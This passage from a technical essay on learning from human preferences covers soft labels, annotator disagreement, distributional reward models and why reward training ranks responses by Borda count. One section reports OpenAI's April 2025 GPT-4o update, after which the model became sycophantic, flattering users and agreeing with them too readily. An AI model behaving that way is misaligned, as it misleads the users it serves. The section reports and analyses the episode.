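Researchers call such a target a soft label. With the usual label of 1, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, so no gap is best. In DPO, where the policy itself supplies the rewards, this can push the policy far from its starting point, and Cho and colleagues show DPO-trained models producing long, rambling answers. With any target below 1, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. Soft labels could therefore improve training even if the vote counts contained no useful information.

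### How much the votes contribute

Comparing vote-based targets with constant label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft label, can separate the two effects. Cho and colleagues made this comparison on SHP with two small models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's answers against those of the same model before preference training, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The test prompts were 360 Reddit posts and 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a separate collection of instructions.

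| Training labels | Pythia, Reddit | Pythia, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA, Reddit | LLaMA, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO (always 1) | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 32.7 ± 1.5 |
| Constant 0.9 | 49.5 ± 2.1 | 51.6 ± 1.5 | 42.3 ± 2.2 | 35.0 ± 1.5 |
| Constant 0.7 | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 48.4 ± 2.2 | 52.1 ± 1.6 |
| Vote-based | 53.4 ± 2.1 | 57.1 ± 1.5 | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 55.4 ± 1.6 |

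The paper calls the margins standard deviations, and their size is consistent with the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. The largest gain is for LLaMA on AlpacaFarm, where vote-based targets beat standard DPO by 22.8 points. But a constant label of 0.7 beats standard DPO by 19.5 points. The 3.3-point difference is about one and a half times the combined margin, so the votes' contribution to this gain is uncertain.

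The results for Pythia are different. Vote-based targets beat DPO by only about one point on AlpacaFarm and half a point on Reddit, well within the margins of error. On AlpacaFarm, they beat the better of the two constant labels by 5.4 points, too much for the choice of prompts to explain. Vote-based targets scored higher than constant ones in all four columns, which is some evidence that varying the label from pair to pair helps.

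A further experiment suggests that even that evidence is fragile. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia with several values of c and tested each version on AlpacaFarm. The win rate was 57.1% with c = 1 but only 49.1% with c = 0.3. Yet every comment in SHP has a score of at least 2, so reducing c from 1 to 0.3 moves no target by more than about 0.03. The target for the 101-to-9 pair, for example, goes from 0.911 to 0.916. If such a small change can lower the win rate by eight points, two training runs with nearly identical labels can differ by more than most of the gains in the table. The researchers also tuned c on the same AlpacaFarm prompts they used to report results, which favours their method.

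A repeat of the experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10. Each score s became 2^s imaginary votes, so scores of 8 and 7 became 256 and 128 votes, giving a target of 0.67. Vote-based training reached 57.4% on prompts from that dataset, compared with 50.1% for DPO. These prompts came from the training set, but the result suggests that graded scores can help even when nobody has voted.

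### One vote for each answer

The formula for the target assumes that every voter chose between A and B. This is true when a panel compares the two responses, and the target is then a sensible estimate of the share who prefer A. But SHP contains Reddit scores, and Reddit users vote on each comment separately. They can upvote both, downvote both or see only one. Cho and colleagues treat each comment's score (its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one) as the number of people who chose it over the other.

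In the example of the hundred readers, B scored 100 and A scored 20. With c = 1, B's target is 101 / 122, or 0.83, but only 40% of the readers prefer B. The formula can't account for the sixty people who voted for both answers. The standard label of 1 is even less accurate, but the soft label makes the estimate look better founded than it is.

Differences in exposure cause a similar error. Suppose two comments get no downvotes and are each upvoted by 20% of their readers, but the first has 500 readers and the second has 100. Their scores are 100 and 20, so the first again gets a target of 0.83, even though readers like the two equally. Ten times as many readers for both would leave the target at 0.83 and make the underlying distribution much narrower. The method accounts for the uncertainty of a small sample, but it treats separate votes on two comments as if they were choices between them.

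At first glance, WorldPM's results suggest that none of this matters. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in score, trained a separate model on each group and tested all of them on five benchmarks.

| Difference in score | Arena choices | RewardBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 70.3% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 71.3% |
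| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 70.7% |

The averages, calculated here from the paper's figures, differ by only about a point. Models trained on pairs with small vote differences scored lower on RewardBench but higher on RM-Bench, another of the five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the vote difference doesn't affect the quality of the data.

This result is compatible with Cho and colleagues' because the two experiments changed different things. Wang and colleagues varied which pairs they used but always gave the higher-scoring answer a label of 1. Their result suggests that a narrow lead identifies the better answer about as often as a wide one, at least for these benchmarks. It doesn't show whether a narrow lead should get a weaker label. They also grouped pairs by the absolute difference between scores, but the vote-based target depends mostly on the ratio. Scores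 of 11 and 1 give a target of 0.86, while scores of 1,011 and 1,001 give 0.50, though both pairs differ by 10.

The measures of success also differ. A benchmark like RewardBench counts how often the reward model scores the right response higher, so doubling every reward would not change the result. The size of the rewards does matter when training a policy, and Cho and colleagues tested policies. A better test would keep the pairs, model and test prompts fixed and compare vote-based targets with the same targets shuffled at random between pairs. Shuffling would keep the average amount of smoothing the same and remove only the information in the votes.

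### Graded labels from annotators

Paid annotators can grade how much better one response is than another, so developers don't have to infer it from vote counts. Meta, like Anthropic, discarded much of this information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could mark the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then treated the top two grades as equivalent and dropped pairs given either of the other two.

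Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and use it as the target in the soft-label loss above. A tie becomes 0.5 and "slightly better" might become 0.75. They assume only that the labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Since the loss is linear in the label, any two unbiased sets of labels have the same expected loss. With unlimited data, graded labels therefore lead to the same reward model as individual yes-or-no votes. But graded labels vary less around the average, so the model is less likely to fit noise in a small dataset. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

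To make the labels unbiased, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This asks annotators to predict other people's preferences, but most people would probably use the phrase to describe their own. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer a short response and give it 0.75, while 40% strongly prefer a long one and give the short response 0. The short response's average label is 0.45, which is wrong as an estimate of its 60% win rate. But this label favours the long response, which also had the higher average utility in the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority. Labels that describe strength of feeling could therefore bring a reward model closer to average utility, as long as people use the scale in similar ways.

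The experiments couldn't test how people use the scale, because the graded labels were simulated. The researchers took the difference between two responses' scores from a large reward model, turned it into a probability, and drew labels that were unbiased by construction. They then trained two small models on these labels and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, averaging over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
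|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On pairs similar to the training data, accuracy rose by less than one point even with exact probabilities, so the benefit was mainly in unfamiliar cases. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and varied how many were ties. Accuracy changed little until every pair was a tie, when the models learned nothing useful. But including ties greatly reduced overconfidence. For the Gemma model, the loss measured against the exact probabilities was 6.48 with no ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

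### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies also collect votes from their users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to help shape its models' behaviour and had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update.

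OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI believed the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025).

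*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the problem to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's explanation is more cautious. Several changes arrived together, so the episode can't show what effect the feedback would have had alone.

User votes also played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and compares total thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use and similar measures. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because of good results with users. If users reward flattery in the moment, training on their votes can make a model more flattering, and that model will tend to pass a test based on similar votes.

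Training targets based on how votes split would be of little use for ChatGPT feedback. A forum answer can have hundreds of voters, but usually only one person sees a particular ChatGPT response, so there is no split to turn into a probability. The reward model has to combine single votes from different people on different conversations. If most users give slightly more thumbs-up to flattering answers, and those who dislike flattery rarely vote, the model will learn to score flattering answers higher for everyone.

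OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and add personalisation features that let users control how ChatGPT behaves. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the newest models depend on any kind of human vote. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in their training is unknown.

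## Telling disagreement between people from labelling error

A soft label can record that 60% of people chose response A and 40% chose response B, but not why. The split may come from error, if everyone would choose A after careful thought and the votes for B are slips. It may come from lasting disagreement, if 60% of people want A, 40% want B, and all of them would vote the same way again. Or most people may be nearly indifferent and pick at random because they have to choose, while the few who care prefer A.

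A developer would want to treat labelling error, lasting disagreement and near-indifference differently. Errors are worth averaging away, but when people have a lasting disagreement, no single answer suits everyone. If people are nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which response the model gives.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices cannot separate the three cases, however many votes there are. Two additions can: asking the same person twice, and letting people say they have no preference. For a 60:40 vote, their model gives these rates:

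| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: everyone has a 60% chance of picking A | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement: 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-indifference: 20% always pick A, 80% toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The gap between the first two columns measures lasting disagreement. A person's lean is their chance of picking A minus their chance of picking B. The gap equals half the variance of this lean across people. In the second row, the leans are +1 and −1, their variance is 0.96, and the gap is 0.48.

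The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which is false if people remember what they said. Asking the same question twice also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times. A person who misread the instructions once may misread them again, and Saravanan and colleagues warn that lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than different values. To tell which it is, researchers have to ask people for their reasons.

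Few datasets support these checks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets that keep each annotator's label are scarce. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same answer. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, was released with averaged scores and no annotator identities.

### Asking the same person twice

PRISM does contain some accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of scores, of which 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. (They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless a few people with many repeats were unusually consistent.)

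In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the exchanges were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these gave no basis for a real preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 involved answers that people could reasonably judge in more than one way. For example, when a chatbot was asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored its neutral reply at both 87 and 54. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases illustrate how people waver but not how often.

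Strong preferences seem to be more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

Discarding inconsistent raters to reduce labelling error can change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases totals towards leniency. But harsh raters may look consistent only because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary.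 The filter may therefore be removing lenient people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

### The case for treating disagreement as error

The error view is strongest for questions with a right answer, because enough votes can make up for individual mistakes. If each voter is right 60% of the time and voters err independently, the majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 people about 98% of the time.

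Pooling votes can work even without a right answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each person's utility for a response as the average utility plus a personal deviation. They proved that the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild technical condition that rules out odd distributions. The deviations may be slips or real tastes, but no response can divide people more than another. This condition fails if, for example, one response is a plain answer that everyone finds acceptable and another is a joke that delights half the readers and annoys the rest.

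Agreement also tends to be higher where people can check the facts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. This suggests that taste adds to disagreement, though the experts were far from unanimous even on law and regulation.

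### Weighting people by agreement

A majority vote counts careless voters as much as careful ones. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) instead estimates each person's reliability without using any known correct answers. It does this with the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from earlier work on combining predictions.

It relies on the fact that accurate people tend to agree with one another. Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and suppose that A and B are right equally often. If two people are right with probabilities p and q and make independent errors, the covariance of their votes is

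(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

If two people are right 90% and 80% of the time, their votes have a covariance of 0.48. If the second is right only 60% of the time, the covariance falls to 0.16. The method puts the covariances for all pairs of people into a matrix and computes its leading eigenvector, the set of weights that best accounts for those covariances. It then multiplies each vote by the voter's weight, adds up the results, and chooses A if the total is positive or B if it is negative.

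Chhan and colleagues tested this on simulated people judging clips of a simulated walking robot. Most of these people erred 15% to 40% of the time. Across crowds of 7, 11 and 15, the weighted labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of cases, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when people differed more in accuracy. Robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better, most clearly with a crowd the researchers had picked because weighting helped it. But in these tests the researchers assumed that disagreement comes from error, since all the simulated people shared one goal and erred independently.

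In a further test, eleven simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups at around zero, with the minority below. A negative weight reverses a person's votes rather than just reducing their influence, so a vote for A counts as a vote for B.

Suppose 60 people and 40 people vote in opposite ways on every pair. The method gives the 60 a positive weight and the 40 an equal negative weight, which turns a 60:40 split into a unanimous 100:0. It treats the minority as reliably wrong, even though their votes are perfectly consistent. We can tell from the calculation which group is larger, but not whether the smaller one is mistaken.

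Chhan and colleagues recognise this and propose using the weights to find minorities. In a test with 150 simulated people, split into groups of 110 and 40, automatic clustering recovered the groups, and separate labels for each group were at least about 99% accurate. Later in training, the robot moved forward and jumped well at the same time, so the simulated people no longer disagreed about the clips and the groups could not be separated. The method requires everyone to judge every pair, which rarely happens with chatbot data, and the researchers have not tested it on real people.

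### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements between annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers obtained individual judgements that the original releases had left out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

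The researchers drew up a list of ten causes and applied it to 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. The most common were these:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
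| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of annotator error. Their figures support this, but less firmly than repeat answers from the same annotators would. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. When the researchers labelled pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale like the one above). Even if two responses differ mainly in length, an annotator who chose the shorter one may not consistently prefer short answers.

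Reading behaviour might also help to identify annotators who were unsure. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators agreed more on responses they re-read, while longer reading paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement. These associations can't be used to establish what caused a particular vote.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, marked each answer as acceptable or not, and briefly explained why. They could accept all three or none. In 70% of the 321 sets of judgements (one per person per prompt), the person accepted more than one answer. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

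The researchers call these extra majority-approved answers a "hidden consensus" that choosing a single winner would discard. The 79% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure mainly shows that people often accept several answers.

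The written reasons are more informative. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three people accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. If they had been forced to choose one, a split vote might have looked like disagreement, even though most of them found both answers acceptable. The study had only 20 participants, so it can't show how common such cases are in Malaysia, let alone elsewhere.

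### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' concept of hidden context covers all these causes. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, which the reward model isn't given as input. An ordinary reward model therefore has to give each response a single score that combines all values of z, in effect by the Borda count.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. When someone prefers A to B, the loss is

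−log Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. The model can therefore account for a close vote with similar means or with wide distributions. A categorical version drops the normal curve and assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels.

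To measure the effect of hidden context across a dataset, the researchers use

r² = variance of m / (variance of m + average of s²)

where both terms range over the responses. A value of 1 means that the response alone determines its utility. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from hidden context.

A 2023 test of the method used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. It had detected the mixture of two standards, although its input didn't include which standard applied to each pair.

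The researchers then checked how often models trained on the combined data preferred a harmful response to a safe one in test pairs. The cautious versions scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched people's helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
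| Mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the lower end of the learned distribution, which penalises a response that scores well by one standard and badly by the other. Learning the distribution did not help on its own. The test was also favourable, because the researchers had combined two datasets that they knew were collected under different instructions.

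Ordinary disagreement was harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree, so guessing scores 0.5. Standard Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The 2023 mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted people's choices less accurately than the standard models.

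Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that a person's utilities for two responses are independent. Readers might disagree about how good two similar long answers are, yet all agree on which is better. Their model allows for this correlation during training and also uses ties and strength of preference. It scored 0.62 and 0.58, and was as accurate as the standard models. A categorical model trained on individual 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest, and a developer who relied on any of these models to find divisive responses would miss many.

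### Does a wide distribution prove disagreement?

Pairwise votes can't determine the absolute width of any distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations in the loss above by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 between two means with standard deviations of 1 fits the votes exactly as well as a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10.

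The r² measure avoids this problem because rescaling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, but it still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. On the same helpfulness data, Siththaranjan and colleagues got an r² of 0.89 from the mean-and-variance model and 0.63 from the categorical one. Hidden context would account for 11% of the variation by the first estimate and 37% by the second.

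Fang and colleagues fix the scale by labelling whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of all judgements put a response above 1. If 84% put it above 0, the normal curve describing those judgements has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% put it above 0, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. However, the labels in their experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so the experiments don't show how widely people's opinions vary.

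Even a correctly measured width has more than one explanation. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count noise as hidden context, so one group of people who waver can produce as wide a distribution as two groups who firmly disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) shows that where to place the randomness is a modelling choice. For the same votes, the Bradley–Terry model places it in the act of choosing and keeps the reward fixed, while a model with normally distributed rewards places it in the reward.

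The shape of a distribution might reveal more than its width. A normal curve has a single peak, so it can't represent one group that loves a response and another that hates it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative method that can produce several peaks. The method produced more peaks for responses on which human annotators disagreed more.

Two peaks in the model's predicted scores for a response don't prove that voters fall into two groups. When the model learns from pairwise votes, it is trained to predict one fixed score for every preferred response and a lower one for every rejected response. A response that sometimes wins and sometimes loses will therefore tend to get a peak near each score, whether the votes split because people's tastes differ or because some people voted carelessly. Developers could use the model to choose which pairs to investigate,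 then show those pairs to the same people again, offer a "no preference" option and ask for reasons.

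## The voting rule inside standard reward training

Votes may split because of error, taste or indifference, but standard training always turns them into one reward for each response. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who train this way are applying a voting rule, even when they mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

The rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in 18th-century France. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. A candidate's points from each voter therefore equal its pairwise wins, meaning the number of candidates that voter ranks below it. For chatbot responses, the Borda score is a response's average win rate against the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

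### Five voters and three answers

Suppose three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A.

| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 |

A wins both its contests. Voting theorists call a response that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda's. (There may not be one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

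But B has the most pairwise wins, with 7 against 6 for A and 2 for C. Each answer takes part in ten individual comparisons, so the Borda scores are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. If we remove C, A comes first because it beats B by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Take one prompt, and write P(a, b) for the share of people who prefer response a to response b. Suppose we have unlimited votes, spread equally over all pairs, and can give each response any reward. For a pair with reward gap d = r(a) − r(b), the Bradley–Terry loss is

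−P(a, b) × log σ(d) − (1 − P(a, b)) × log σ(−d)

The first step is to differentiate this. Since the derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), the slope of the loss with respect to d is

σ(d) − P(a, b)

which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.

The reward r(a) appears in every pair that includes a. At the minimum, a slight change in r(a) must leave the total loss unchanged, so the slopes for those pairs must add up to zero:

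sum over b ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b ≠ a of P(a, b)

Dividing both sides by the number of other responses shows that each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. This holds even if the fitted reward gets every individual win rate wrong.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. The sum on the left leaves out a different response each time, so we add a's comparison with itself, σ(0) = ½, to both sides. Now define

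f(t) = sum over all responses b of σ(t − r(b))

With m responses, the equation becomes

f(r(a)) = ½ + (m − 1) × Borda score of a

The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t because the logistic function does. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a similar proof that compares two responses directly.

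In the example of the five voters, the best rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Answer | Actual win rates | Predicted win rates | Average, actual and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 42% over B, 78% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 58% over A, 82% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 22% over A, 18% over B | 20% |

The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most prefer A. Optimisation then magnifies the error. If the policy starts out giving all three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, it ends up giving B about 95% of the time.

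Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda score. Since this reward reflects only how much training has changed a response's probability, the response with the highest Borda score can remain rare if the starting model rarely produced it. They add that another method, identity preference optimisation, explicitly uses the Borda score as its objective.

### From chess tournaments to RLHF

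The theorem dates from 1928, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players who had played different numbers of games. Organisers normally had every player meet every other equally often and ranked them by games won. In the English version of his paper, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), Zermelo accepts this method for producing a ranking but says it "fails completely" when a tournament breaks off early. His solution was the model now named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952.

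Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains that Zermelo also proved that his fitted strengths rank players in the same order as their total wins if every pair of players has met equally often. Lester Ford found this independently in 1957. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that the logistic model is the only one of its kind with this property. With any other curve, the slope of the loss would give some errors more weight than others, and total wins would no longer determine the order.

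Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues linked this work to voting in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023. Halpern and colleagues note that versions of the result from Zermelo's time until the 1980s assumed the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so the result also holds when people disagree or when there is any other kind of hidden context.

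The theorem requires balanced comparisons, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out. If one response mostly faces weak opponents and another mostly faces strong ones, the fitted rewards adjust for the opponents' strength, as Zermelo originally intended, and may not rank responses by their number of wins. A modified version of the theorem holds if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. The Borda score is then an average weighted by how often each opponent is drawn.

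A second condition is that a best set of rewards exists. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward rises, so there is no minimum. To fix this, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large rewards, which leaves the Borda order unchanged.

Real training meets these conditions only roughly. A typical prompt has a few responses and perhaps one vote per pair, so the reward model has to learn from similar prompts. It also uses the same parameters to score every response, so adjusting one reward affects others.

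Two experiments checked the result with trained models. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues used numbers between 0 and 1 in place of responses. Below 0.8, a number's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda score calculated from this set-up drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned reward closely followed the Borda score.

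In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) went on to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name its favourite colour. They used 2,048 comparisons drawn from a simulated population with the same preferences as the five voters, where three-fifths ranked blue over red over green and two-fifths ranked red over green over blue. After standard RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time, although blue was the Condorcet winner. When they left green out of the comparisons, it answered "blue" almost every time.

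The experiment uses one prompt with three possible answers and thousands of votes, which comes close to the theorem's ideal conditions. It confirms that the effect still occurs with random sampling and reinforcement learning, but a commercial reward model may follow the Borda score less closely.

### Majority labels give a different rule

Many developers keep only a panel's majority choice for each pair, which changes the voting rule. Every P(a, b) in the proof becomes 1 if most people prefer a and 0 if most prefer b. A response's win rates then sum to the number of majority contests it wins, and the reward ranks responses by that number. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule, after Arthur Copeland, who described it in 1951.

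In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because no other response can win all its contests. But it ignores how large each majority is, so B's unanimous victory over C counts the same as A's 3-to-2 victory over B.

The panel has to be large enough for its majority to match the population's. Suppose a large population splits between the two rankings in the same 60:40 proportion, and a developer picks new people at random for each judgement. With panels of three, A wins the label in 65% of its contests with each of B and C. B wins 35% of its contests with A and all of those with C, an average of 68%, so B still comes first. With panels of five, A's average rises to 68% and B's falls to 66%, which puts A first. A developer who enlarged the panels just to get cleaner labels would therefore change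 the answer the model learns to give from B to A.

### When Borda and average utility agree

Pooled votes can rank responses by average utility if no response divides people more than another. This is because, when two responses have equally spread-out utilities, the one with the higher average is more likely to beat any third response, so it also has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. The company behind it asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content.

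Suppose 80% of customers are high-income students who value an answer that omits the grant at 0.5 and one that mentions it at 0.45. The other 20% are low-income students, who value the two answers at 0.1 and 0.9. Mentioning the grant gives the higher average utility, 0.54 against 0.42. But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, and its reward is higher by log 4, or 1.39. If the two answers start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the trained assistant would omit the grant about a million times for every time it mentioned it.

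Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and average utility can differ even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Suppose three of the five voters value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other two value them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The average utilities are then 0.76 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.20 for C, which is the same order as the majority votes, but B still has the highest Borda score.

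The reason is that the Borda score uses a response's position in each person's ranking. For people who always choose the response they value more, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

Borda score of a = average over people of F(u(a))

where u(a) is a person's utility for a, and F(u(a)) is the share of all responses that the same person values less than a, counting ties as half. (Here a response's comparison with itself also counts, as a tie.) Average utility would be the average of u(a) itself.

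F can't rise above 1, however much someone loves a response. Suppose a person's utilities for the possible responses follow a normal curve. A response at the mean adds 0.50 to the average, one that is one standard deviation better adds 0.84, one that is two better adds 0.98, and one that is three better adds 0.999. The first standard deviation of extra utility adds 0.34, while the third adds only about 0.02. Strong dislikes are compressed in the same way.

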